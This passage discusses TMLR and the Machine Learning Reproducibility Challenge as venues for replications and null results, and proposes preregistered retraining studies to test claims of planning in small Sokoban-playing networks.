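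*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) asks reviewers whether the evidence supports the claims and whether some readers would be interested, and does not require a new method, so it suits replications and null results. Cruz published the follow-up on Leela's look-ahead there in 2025. The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge, which invites researchers to check published papers, has also worked with TMLR to publish reports.

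For claims about planning, these venues would be most useful if they encouraged retraining as well as reanalysis. The Sokoban networks are small and their training code is public, so a group could submit a plan to train ten new agents, agree on the tests with reviewers, and publish the results whatever they were. At least one of the tests could be chosen by a reviewer who is sceptical of the claim.
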